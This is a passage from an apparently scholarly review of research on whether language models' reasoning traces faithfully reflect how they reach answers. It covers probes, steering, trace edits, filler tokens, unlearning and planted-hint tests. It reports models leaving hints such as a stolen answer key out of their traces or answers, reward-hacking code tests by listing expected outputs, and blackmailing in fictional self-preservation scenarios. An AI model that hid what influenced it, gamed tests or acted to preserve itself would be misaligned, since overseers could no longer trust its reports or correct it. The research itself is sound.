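They kept only problems that the model got wrong without a trace and on which the full trace raised its confidence by at least 0.5. This removes the easy questions that produced most of the performative reasoning in R1. On average, the models still committed to an answer around the middle of the trace. Gemma 4 26B often did so after 13 to 23% of the tokens, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68%. For GPT-OSS 20B, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the next largest, so the answer usually emerged in one sentence.

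The sentences before a sudden jump can still be necessary. Someone doing long multiplication can't give the answer until the last addition, but they need all the rows above it. Traces in which the model made a confident guess and later dropped it were more than twice as long as traces that went straight to the final answer.

Datta and colleagues also applied forced answering to easier tasks, including some where the model only had to choose a tool. With Qwen3-4B, the answer changed during the trace for just 32% of queries, and the model wrote an average of 760 tokens after the last change. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) likewise found that a preference for the final answer usually formed before the answer was readable in the text.

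Other models seem to need most of the trace. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) cut traces at ten points and found that the probability of the final answer kept rising towards the end in nearly every model and training run. The share of the trace that comes after the model commits to an answer varies a good deal with the model, the task and the rule used to identify that point.

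### A step-by-step comparison of nine models

In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven benchmarks, checking at every step whether the model had committed to the correct answer and whether that answer had appeared in the text yet. They measured commitment with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final stage to activations from an earlier layer to see which token they already make most likely. A model counted as committed when the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. The two measures agreed at 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task called ProsQA to 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems.

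Li and colleagues sorted 168,302 mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of mismatches, the trace continued while the internal answer hardly changed. Large internal shifts that the text did not reflect made up 19.9%, and confident disagreements between the internal answer and the text made up 15.5%. The other two types were silent corrections and cases where the model committed to an answer at least two steps before the text showed it. The 58.0% is a share of the mismatches, so it doesn't mean that the internal answer hardly changes during most of the reasoning.

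Li and colleagues call the most common type "confabulated steps". The name is misleading because the measure doesn't test whether the text is false, and a step of this type can be an accurate statement about the problem. One of their checks is also close to circular. In 314 traces, the committed answer never changed during such a step, but they had identified these steps by how little the internal answer changed.

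The truncation test is more informative. Cutting a trace at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it at a random step, which is evidence that the model had what it needed by then. It is weaker evidence that the later text was useless, because many of the random cuts presumably fell before the model had reached an answer.

The study also complicates the idea that harder questions produce more faithful traces. Agreement between the internal answer and the text tended to be lower where writing a trace improved accuracy most (correlation −0.42). Much of that result depends on ProsQA, and a rank correlation was not significant. But Scalena and colleagues also found that the commitment point depended more on the model family than on difficulty. The contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond is clear for R1 but may not be a general rule.

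### Answers decoded before the trace and then changed

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, looked for a model's answer before its reasoning trace had begun, then tried to change that answer. They call an answer reached by this point *pre-committed*. They used five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters) trained to follow instructions but not specifically to reason at length. The models answered four kinds of yes-or-no questions.

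For each kind, the researchers recorded activations at the last token before the trace. They averaged these activations over the questions the model went on to answer "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the second average from the first to get $w = \mu_{\text{yes}} - \mu_{\text{no}}$. They then scored new questions by how closely their activations aligned with $w$. The table gives the probability that a random "yes" question scored higher than a random "no" question, so guessing would give 0.5.

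| Task | Lowest and highest of the five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 |
| Judging whether an action is acceptable | 0.993 to 0.998 |
| Judging whether a claim about sport is plausible | 0.808 to 0.961 |
| Deducing an order from clues | 0.688 to 0.878 |

The probe did worst on deduction, where writing a trace helped most. Gemma 2 9B, for example, improved from 65.4% to 89.6% when it wrote one. Both results make sense if the models work out such answers while writing.

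To test whether the direction $w$ affects the answer, Cox and colleagues took questions that the model had answered correctly and pushed it towards the other answer by adding a multiple of $w$ to one layer's activations at every token after the prompt. As a control, they pushed equally hard in a random direction at right angles to $w$. The random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as expected if the model were guessing between two options. Pushing along $w$ flipped more answers, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models.

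Steering also changed the traces. When asked whether it was plausible that Lionel Messi had shot a free throw, a model steered towards "yes" wrote that Messi is a basketball player. Cox and colleagues call this confabulation, because the model invented a premise to support the answer. In other traces, the premises were true but the conclusion did not follow from them. One model correctly stated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" to be implausible.

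Another model, GPT-5-mini, classified a random sample of 200 steered traces. It found 47 with false premises that supported the answer and 40 with true premises that did not, and it judged 5 to be sound. The other 108, more than half of the sample, had both faults, and this kind of bad reasoning became more common as the steering grew stronger.

The invented premises are still hard to explain as general damage, since a confused model would not be especially likely to make up facts that fit the new answer. The result resembles Rosen's account of the opera dream, in which the dreamer adds the soaked soprano to make sense of the water. It is also open to the same objection as the choice-blindness experiments, because the researchers created the mismatch and did not show how often models invent premises without intervention.

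Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer. They may have pushed it directly towards the word "yes", regardless of the trace, and the limes example fits that explanation well. Stopping the steering just before the answer would separate the two possibilities. When the researchers supplied a trace supporting the opposite answer, the models also often gave up the one they had pre-committed to.

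The steering did not carry over to GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason. The probe scored above 0.9 only for anachronisms, and even on that task, pushing along $w$ had hardly more effect than the random pushes. The model may rely more on what it writes, or this kind of steering may be too crude to change its answer.

### Decodable, decided and used

A probe that correctly predicts a model's answer may be detecting only the word the model is about to write. Just before a model writes "Jupiter", its activations must contain whatever it needs to produce that word, even if it hasn't settled on an answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. At the token just before a trace first mentioned a wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict that candidate and another to predict the final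 answer. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing, and the second was right 22.1% of the time, compared with 18.6% for guessing.

They got the opposite result in a setting closer to Boppana and colleagues' experiment, using Qwen3-8B, MMLU questions and attention probes over the whole trace. The probe for the final answer beat its baseline by 62.8 percentage points, and the probe for the next option mentioned beat its own by 23.0. The final answer was readable even before the trace mentioned any option. When the model was wrong, the final-answer probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so its accuracy did not come simply from solving the questions.

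Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the probe together, so they cannot tell what reversed the result. Their findings don't overturn the evidence for early answers in R1, but a study that relies on a probe should include this control. The logit lens seems especially prone to this problem because it reads activations as predictions of the next token.

A probe may find information about the answer that the model does not use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, trained probes to detect carries as versions of Olmo-3 7B added large numbers. At the end of the prompt, the probes correctly predicted whether a column would receive a carry 71 to 74% of the time, against a baseline of 57%. But pushing the activations along the probe's direction changed the answer no more than pushing them in random directions. This does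 not prove that the model ignores carries, because it may store them in a more complicated form than the probe assumes. Still, an accurate probe is not enough to show what produced the answer.

There is also some evidence that models use the answer encoded in their activations. Li and colleagues removed the direction corresponding to the answer from a model's activations, and in one case 55% of its answers switched between right and wrong. That was the largest effect they found after trying several strengths, so it probably overestimates the usual effect.

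### Interrupting the trace

Forced answering partly avoids the problem of use, because the model itself produces the answer. Its weakness is that it interrupts the reasoning. Developers train models to answer after a finished trace, so a trace that stops mid-argument is unfamiliar input. Scalena and colleagues point out that the added text also pushes a model to commit to an answer when it might have kept reasoning.

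Dalton found that supplying only part of a reasoning trace can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. On 100 addition problems, two versions of the model were right 98 and 99% of the time with no trace. When Dalton supplied two-thirds of a trace and forced an answer, accuracy fell to between 17 and 22%. With the complete trace, it recovered to between 89 and 96%. The models could still add, so the unfinished calculation probably led them to give a partial result as the answer.

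This also affects the commitment point, which Dalton defined as the point after which every forced answer was correct. No more than 18.8% of traces in any condition had reached it by halfway, although the models could have answered many of the questions correctly before they started reasoning. A researcher who looked only at the first forced answer would have concluded that the models had decided at once.

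How an experimenter wakes a sleeper seems to affect dream recall similarly. With a model, though, the experimenter can at least word the question several ways at the same point in its reasoning and see whether the answer changes.

### Checks that leave the answer unchanged

Text after the commitment point may still serve a purpose. Suppose a model reaches the right answer at step 7 and spends the next ten steps checking it. If the check finds no error, the probe readings and forced answers do not change. Idle repetition would give the same results. Checking and repetition would give different results only when the early answer was wrong, because a real check would sometimes correct it.

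Such corrections do occur. In Cheng and colleagues' study, 11 to 16% of the traces proposed more than one answer, and R1 changed its mind about the Python question after the probe had reached 90%. These cases are a minority, but checking an answer is useful even if most checks find no mistake. Scalena and colleagues likewise warn that the later text may adjust the model's confidence or help it with follow-up questions.

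*Drop the Act* makes a related distinction between whether a model keeps writing after its answer is recoverable and whether its premises support the answer. A model can continue a valid proof long after it could have answered, or give a short, invalid argument and stop as soon as the answer is recoverable. Neither property shows whether the answer "Saturn" depended on the flattening argument, so the experimenter would have to change the argument to find out.

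## Editing the trace to see whether the answer depends on it

If a model works out its answer in the trace, changing the trace should change the answer. In the planet example, suppose an experimenter edits the argument about flattening. If the answer changes from Saturn to Jupiter, that would show that the argument can influence the answer. If the answer is still Saturn, the model may have ignored the edit, or it may have corrected the error.

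### Four edits from 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced four edits that researchers still use, for example in *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026). Lanham and colleagues tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's traces were short, averaging about four sentences.

- *Truncation:* they cut the trace after each sentence and forced an answer.
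- *Inserted mistakes:* a second model rewrote one sentence to contain an error, and the first model continued from there.
- *Paraphrase:* a model that could not see the question reworded the beginning of the trace, and the first model continued.
- *Filler:* they replaced the whole trace with rows of dots.

Truncating the trace or inserting mistakes into it tests whether the model had settled on its answer before finishing the trace. Paraphrasing the trace tests whether its exact wording carries hidden information. Replacing the trace with filler tests whether it helps only by giving the model more tokens to compute over.

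In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so the right answer is that 7.2% of the population have at least four. When the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%, the model calculated 6%. That was not an option, and the model chose 4.67%, so its answer clearly depended on the trace.

To compare tasks, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the edited trace led to the original answer and measured the area above the curve. An area of zero means the edits never changed the answer. The table shows four of the eight tasks.

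| Task | Truncation | Inserted mistakes | Accuracy gained by writing a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| Logic exam questions | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 point |
| Text completion | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 points |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 points |

On the logic questions, the trace often changed the answer but hardly improved accuracy, so a trace can influence answers without being useful. On seven of the eight tasks, writing a trace changed the answers of a 13-billion-parameter model more often than those of the larger model. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a more capable model relies less on the trace because it can answer more questions without one.

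Filler did not improve accuracy, so the researchers concluded that extra computation did not explain why traces helped. Paraphrasing the traces did not reduce accuracy, so they concluded that hidden information in the wording did not explain it either.

### What newer models do with dots

Some newer models do answer more accurately with filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) placed dots, numbers or letters between a question and its answer. This filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72% on questions such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, and from 31% to 61% on systems of equations. Filler placed before the question did not help, presumably because the model had nothing to work on yet.

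They then took the stored activations at the dots from one question and put them into another question that needed a different fact but the same addition. With 100 dots, the model gave the first question's answer 13% of the time. The dots were the same in both cases, so the change in the answer came from the activations. Another language model, given a list of words and numbers decoded from the activations, identified the intermediate results in 82 to 94% of cases.

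A model can therefore do useful computation during a trace whose text reveals nothing about that computation. This does not show that models also do hidden computation while writing ordinary sentences. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its working for the equations, each intermediate value became readable in its activations just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values were spread across the filler in an order that resembled the model's calculation when it had no trace. Writing the steps seems to have changed how the model did the calculation.

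### Models that correct the edits

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, repeated the mistake and paraphrase tests on nine models trained to reason at length. They used 600 mathematics problems that every model could solve, along with sets of science and logic problems. They edited each trace at one of five points, then let the model continue eight times. The edits included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, random characters and a paragraph from Wikipedia.

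In most cases, the models still reached the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. They often objected to the inserted text. When the inserted text was a Wikipedia paragraph about slavery, one model wrote that its problem was about a two-digit number and returned to the problem.

In 2023, an unchanged answer on the mistake test suggested that the model was not using the trace. That inference is now weaker, because a model that writes "Wait, no" and repairs the error has used the trace even though its answer stays the same. Reading the continuation can identify such cases, but a model may also correct a mistake without mentioning it.

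Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it ought to be harmless. The reworded traces expressed less doubt, and the models continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences in untouched traces expressed doubt, compared with about 8% after paraphrasing. In some models, rewording only the first tenth of a trace made the trace about 60% shorter. The change of style may have led the models to check their work less, which is a simpler explanation for the lower accuracy than the loss of information hidden in the original wording. Paraphrasing is not fully comparable with the other edits, because it changed everything written so far and the others changed a single step.

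Adding "Wait" also affected how often the model recovered from an edit. On the logic problems, it raised the recovery rate by 20.5 percentage points when the experimenters had inserted the start of an unrelated argument early in the trace. After most other edits, it raised the rate by no more than about three points. "Wait" may therefore make the model more likely to change its mind, even if the word is poor evidence that the model has just done so.

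### Text the model would not have written

An inserted sentence may have little effect because it doesn't fit what the model was doing. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested this in fictional scenarios where models could blackmail someone or expose private information. They inserted sentences meant to discourage the models from doing so, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences that were handwritten or taken from other traces changed the models' behaviour only slightly on average.

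They also reran the model many times from the same point and selected sentences it wrote that were similar in meaning to the handwritten ones. These had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail altogether. A weak response to a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that the model ignores its trace.

After a sentence is removed, the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues therefore reran the trace until the idea no longer reappeared, then compared the outcomes. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" were gone after a few attempts, and removing them made almost no difference to what the models finally did. Sentences that set out a plan were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect.

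Macar and colleagues think this result challenges the idea that self-preservation drives the blackmail. It is good evidence that the sentences about survival had little influence, but weaker evidence about the motive, since a model could act to protect itself without writing that it was doing so.

### Sufficiency, completeness and necessity

These experiments measure several different things, and Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) offer a way to separate them in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*. They write $P$ for the prompt, $C$ for the trace and $A$ for the answer. When a trace is faithful, information relevant to the answer should travel from $P$ through $C$ to $A$, with little going directly from $P$ to $A$. They set three conditions.

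A trace is *sufficient* if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer:

$$H(A \mid C) \text{ is low}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is zero when the answer is certain and, with four options, reaches 2 bits when all are equally likely.

A trace is *complete* if the prompt adds almost nothing about the answer once the trace is known:

$$I(P; A \mid C) = H(A \mid C) - H(A \mid P, C) \approx 0$$

A trace is *necessary* if changing it changes the answer. Nobody can establish this by reading traces, because it requires an intervention.

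One way to measure these properties is to limit what the model can attend to when it answers. Blocking the answer's direct access to the prompt tests completeness, and blocking its access to the trace tests necessity. In each case, the experimenter calculates how far the answer probabilities move, using a measure called KL divergence:

$$D_{\text{complete}} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid C)\big)$$

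$$D_{\text{necessary}} = D_{KL}\big(p(A \mid P, C) \,\|\, p(A \mid P)\big)$$

To test whether a trace is sufficient, Jia and colleagues use a separate model to predict the answer from the trace. They also measure how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the prompt and trace tokens. The answer should change little when the prompt is edited if the trace is complete, and change a lot when the trace is edited if the trace is necessary.

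### A trace that is sufficient but not necessary

Suppose the user asks the planet question without suggesting an answer. The model writes that Jupiter turns once in just under ten hours, Saturn in about ten and a half, Neptune in sixteen and Earth in twenty-four, so Jupiter has the shortest day. The table gives invented probabilities for the model's answer.

| What the model can use | Jupiter | Saturn | Neptune | Earth |
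|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and trace | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Trace alone | 97% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Question alone | 94% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Question and a trace edited to favour Saturn | 93% | 5% | 1% | 1% |

The trace is sufficient, because on its own it reduces the entropy to 0.24 bits, and complete, because adding the question changes nothing. But it is not necessary, because removing it shifts the probabilities by only 0.014 bits, compared with 1.76 bits if the model could only guess without it. A reader who saw only the trace would think it explained the answer very well, even though the model would have given the same answer without it.

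The third row shows that the model can answer without the trace, but it may still have used the rotation periods when they were there, just as people sometimes look up a phone number they could have recalled. The fourth row is ambiguous too, because the model may have ignored the edited figures or corrected them.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a version of the filler test that replaces the whole trace with a single "..." and counts the trace as faithful only if the answer changes. Under that rule, this trace is unfaithful. The rule measures reliance on the trace fairly directly, but it penalises models that can already answer without it.

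### What the three conditions miss

The original planet trace uses flattening to argue for Saturn and never mentions the user's remark. Anyone reading the trace can predict the answer, so $H(A \mid C)$ is close to zero. The value of the completeness formula cannot exceed $H(A \mid C)$, so it is also close to zero. If rewriting the argument to favour Jupiter also changes the answer, the trace meets all three conditions even though it omits the remark that prompted the argument.

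Jia and colleagues call the three properties logically independent, but by their definitions a trace that determines the answer must also be complete. Their measurements can still conflict, because they test sufficiency with a separate model and the other two properties with the original model.

Even with direct access to the prompt blocked, information from the prompt can also reach the answer through the stored activations of the trace tokens. A row of dots could therefore pass this test for completeness if the model had done its calculation in the dots' activations. It would fail the test for sufficiency, because a separate model would see only the dots.

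To check their measures, Jia and colleagues compared two models on questions where a planted hint had changed the answer. One model's traces acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and the other's in 54.3%. The entropy and sensitivity measures ranked the first model as more faithful, as expected, but $D_{\text{necessary}}$ ranked the second as more faithful. This is a modest test, because with only two models a measure has an even chance of ranking them correctly by luck.

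The researchers' training experiments are more encouraging. They rewarded models for repairing code that passed a visible set of tests, and the models learned to cheat by listing the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the traces almost never revealed this. When the researchers let only the trace tokens contribute directly to the weight updates, the models still cheated but were much more likely to write the list in the trace.

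### Steps that look important and steps that matter

Even when an answer depends on a trace, a reader may not be able to tell which steps it depends on. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) compared how important each step looked with how much it changed the likely answer. They used three Qwen3 models and 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks, and collected ten traces per problem. The main tests of these judgments of importance used traces from the smallest model, with its extended reasoning mode switched off.

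For each step, they reran the model 50 times from just before it and 50 times from just after, and counted how often it reached the original answer. The difference is the step's *advantage*:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{share matching after the step} - \text{share matching before it}$$

They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed this share by more than 10 percentage points. To reduce noise, they pooled results from neighbouring steps where the share stayed level.

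In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and later that its error might be in the coordinates of point A. The first sentence had no effect, while the second raised the share from about 52% to 94%, although the two look equally important.

The readers in this study were four language models. They had to find the consequential steps, which made up only about 2% of all steps. Without special training, the best reader scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Du and colleagues then trained the readers on examples and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each reader ranked highest.

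| Original answer | Top-ranked steps that were consequential | Approximate ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Right | 8–16% | 72% |

The trained readers did well on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but Du and colleagues note that this may be partly because the decisive step was often the one that stated the answer. In traces that ended in a correct answer, the readers missed most of the steps that made a difference.

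Advantage measures only a narrow kind of importance. Suppose a model multiplying 17 by 45 always writes 315 for 7 times 45. The step has no advantage because the model was certain to write it, yet changing 315 to 415 could make the answer wrong. A reader who marks that step as important is wrong by this measure, even though the step is important in the ordinary sense. The study is strong evidence that readers cannot tell where a trace could have gone differently, but weaker evidence that they misjudge which steps the calculation needs.

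Du and colleagues also found that with extended reasoning on, the share of traces that were likely from the first step onwards to end correctly rose from 24% to 61%. They infer that the model had effectively solved these problems before it began. But every rerun includes new reasoning, so a model that reliably works out the answer along the way would give the same result.

### Removing a step from the weights

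Deleting a sentence from a trace does not delete the knowledge behind it. The model may still have learned that Saturn is the most flattened planet, and can use that fact whether or not the trace states it. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, tried to remove the knowledge itself:

1. They had the model answer a question with and without a trace, and kept only questions where the two answers agreed.
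2. They split the trace into sentences and chose one.
3. They adjusted the model's weights over five rounds to make the content words of that sentence less likely, changing only parts of the network thought to store facts.
4. They asked the question again without a trace. If the answer changed, they counted the original trace as faithful.

They repeated this for each sentence, starting from the original model each time. The changes left at least 94% of answers to other questions unchanged and hardly affected scores on a general knowledge test.

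Across four models and four question sets, unlearning at least one step changed the answer for 22% to 71% of traces, and inserting mistakes changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the larger effect in 12 of the 16 comparisons, which fits the idea that models can often recover information removed only from the text.

Human readers in the study also rated how well individual steps supported the answer. Their ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning those steps, rising to 0.27 after the researchers excluded steps whose removal made the original answer more likely. People, too, seem poor at spotting the influential steps, though a step can logically support an answer even if the model didn't rely on it.

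In the final step of the unlearning test, the model answers without a trace, so the test does not measure whether writing the trace affected the answer. A trace written entirely after the decision could pass if it stated the facts the model used to decide. A faithful trace could also fail because the model could reach the same answer another way, so Tutek and colleagues treat their figures as a lower bound on faithfulness.

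That lower bound depends on how precisely the method removes a fact. Unlearning a sentence about Saturn's shape might also damage what the model knows about Saturn's rotation, and checks on unrelated questions would not reveal this. The method also cannot measure the effect of the user's remark, because the remark is in the prompt and the method only tests influences stored in the weights.

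## Planting a hint and checking whether the trace mentions it

Researchers plant a remark themselves to look for influences that they can't find by editing a trace, such as the user's remark about Saturn. They then know one cause of the answer without relying on the model's account, much as Konkoly and colleagues knew which soundtracks they had played to sleeping participants.

### How the test works

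The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the trace in those cases acknowledges the hint.

The result is an acknowledgement rate, which many papers call a faithfulness rate:

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{cases that switched and acknowledged the hint}}{\text{cases that switched}}$$

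The third step matters because if a hint had no effect, a trace that doesn't mention it has left nothing out. But a model may also switch answers for some other reason and reach the hinted answer by chance. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter test that uses hints pointing to wrong answers, keeps only questions the model answers correctly without a hint, and avoids multiple choice, so that the model is unlikely to guess the hinted answer.

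Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They hinted at an answer by, for example, attributing it to an authority or arranging the options in a pattern that pointed to it. The models' answers followed these hints, but their traces rarely mentioned them.

Those models had not been trained to reason at length. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested two that had, using six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. According to Young's summary of this work in *Lie to Me* (2026), traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long trace is not a sign of openness. Chen and colleagues also found that when training rewarded models for exploiting hints, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the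 time.

Most of these experiments use misleading hints, and the results may not carry over to helpful ones. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on a set of logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

### Twelve open-weight models

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 both date from early 2025, and results from two models may not hold for others. Young therefore ran the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models from nine developers. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and GPQA-Diamond, once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for 41,832 runs in total. All six hints for a question pointed to the same wrong option.

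One hint added no text and just moved the wrong option to position A. It changed only 186 answers, and Young left it out of the main comparison. The other five hints changed 10,276 answers. Young measured acknowledgement in two ways, both shown in the table. In the first, another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged each trace. In the second, a pipeline searched for telltale phrases and passed any trace without one to a panel of three other models.

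| Hint | What the model read | Changed answers | Sonnet judge | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | It had chosen this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | Tags around the question give this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | The automatic grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
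| Unethical | Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

By the Sonnet judge's count, the rate at which individual models acknowledged hints ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Size explained very little of this variation. QwQ and OLMo-3.1, which both have 32 billion parameters, differed by almost 25 percentage points. In the two families with an older and a newer model, the newer one acknowledged more hints. Young infers that training matters more than size, which is plausible, but the 12 models differ in too many ways to tell which part of the training is responsible.

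Averages also hide large differences between types of hint for the same model. When a hint changed its answer, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged it 96.4% of the time for grader hints but 24.2% for professor hints. Someone who tested it only with grader hints would have concluded that it almost always acknowledges hints that change its answer.

Young had expected models to acknowledge subtle hints such as metadata least often, but under the Sonnet judge, the two hints that apply social pressure had the lowest acknowledgment rates. Young suggests that admitting deference conflicts with training to reason independently, while a stolen answer key prompts the model to discuss ethics. This explanation came after the results, and the low rate for consistency hints may instead reflect answers that changed by chance. Moving an option to position A changed 186 answers, some presumably by chance. If a similar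 number changed by chance when the model read a consistency hint, they would make up more than a quarter of the 650 consistency cases, and in those cases the hint would have had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

### Mentioning a hint and relying on it

The professor hint ranks second from last in one column of the table and first in the other. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) attributes such disagreements to a difference in what the classifiers detect. The phrase search accepts any trace that refers to the hint, while the Sonnet judge was meant to accept only traces that treat the hint as a reason for the answer.

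Suppose the planet trace began, "The user thinks it's Saturn, but I should work it out," and then gave the flattening argument. The phrase search would count this as an acknowledgement, but the judge probably would not. For the professor hint, the pipeline accepted 883 traces that the judge rejected, and rejected only two that the judge accepted.

The judge's standard is closer to faithfulness, because a trace like this one misdescribes how the remark affected the answer. A bare mention could still warn someone who is checking the trace for outside influence. The models nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half of the cases the judge did not find that the trace relied on the professor's opinion. Under either standard, the figures no longer support a simple claim that models hide social pressure.

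The choice of classifier also changes which models look best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the pipeline and seventh by the judge, while OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third, although *Lie to Me* describes the ranking of models as stable. Young did not use human labels to determine which classifier was more accurate. The pipeline's panel also read only the first 4,000 characters of a trace, or roughly 1,000 tokens. Both OLMo models had median trace lengths of over 3,000 tokens, so the panel could easily have missed an acknowledgement near the end.

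R1's 74.8% in this study doesn't show that it had become more open about hints since Chen and colleagues measured 39%. Young used blunter hints, one of which told the model outright to use the stolen answer. The two studies also used different instructions for judging the traces, and the version of R1 may have changed. The choice of classifier matters too, since the pipeline gave R1 94.8%. These rates can only be interpreted alongside the hints and classifier that produced them.

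### The trace and the final answer

Young also used lists of keywords, such as "professor" and "grader", to search for the hint separately in the trace and in the text that the model wrote for the user afterwards. The table shows six of the models and the approximate average for all 12.

| Model | Hint mentioned in the trace | Hint mentioned in the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
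| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| Average of 12 models | 87.5% | 28.6% |

Of the hint experiments, this one comes closest to collecting concurrent and later reports of the same cause. The trace and the answer come from the same run, the same word lists apply to both, and the run without a hint gives independent evidence that the hint made a difference. Konkoly and colleagues had similar pairs of reports for the six puzzles that dreamers signalled about during sleep but did not describe on waking. The dreamers probably forgot the puzzles, but forgetting is unlikely to explain omissions in GPT-OSS-120B's answers, because the model still had its whole trace available when it wrote them.

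Keyword matching probably overstates how often traces acknowledge a hint's influence, since a trace may mention a professor because the question is about one, or mention a hint only to dismiss it. The search could also miss acknowledgements that use other words. But GPT-OSS-120B switched to the hinted answer in 769 cases, and such errors could hardly turn similar rates into 93% and zero.

The prompt told models to select exactly one answer and did not ask for reasons, so a model that left the hint out of its answer was not necessarily concealing it. The gap may therefore not support Young's conclusion that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it when they answer. The final answer comes after the reasoning, as a retrospective report does, but experiments that ask for an explanation afterwards are a better test of what a model will disclose. Whatever the motive, someone checking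 GPT-OSS-120B for the influence of these hints would need to read its traces, which mention most of them, because its answers reveal nothing about them.

### Incomplete traces and false ones

In all these rates, a trace that doesn't mention the hint counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava object that this confuses an incomplete account with a false one. A model's computation is spread over a huge number of activations, so any description of it in ordinary sentences has to leave things out. A trace could therefore omit the hint and still accurately reflect the rest of the reasoning.

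They first repeated the standard result with three small models, from 3 to 8 billion parameters, and three kinds of hint. One was a professor's opinion, and another gave the answer in metadata. The third used black squares to mark the correct options in a few worked examples and the suggested option in the question itself. In every combination of model, hint and question set, at least 80% of the traces that should have mentioned the hint did not.

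They then took the traces that didn't mention the hint and ran two of the tests for whether an answer depends on its trace. Replacing the trace with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model. For that model, unlearning a single step changed the answer in at least half of the cases where the test could be applied. These traces were evidently connected to the answers, but a trace can pass such tests and still omit what prompted it, as the flattening argument does.

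### Sampling the same question many times

If the hint shapes the model's reasoning in every run and the trace simply doesn't always have room for it, some runs should mention it. Zaman and Srivastava therefore generated 128 traces for each question and kept the $n$ that ended in the hinted answer. If $c$ of these mention the hint, then the chance that at least one of $k$ randomly chosen traces mentions it is

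$$\text{faithful@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

which they average over questions. Under the professor hint, one model, Gemma 3 4B, came close to 90% at $k = 16$, while the other two stayed below 50%. For metadata and black squares, the curves hardly rose at all. A larger reasoning model, Qwen3-32B, improved with all three hints, though most with the professor.

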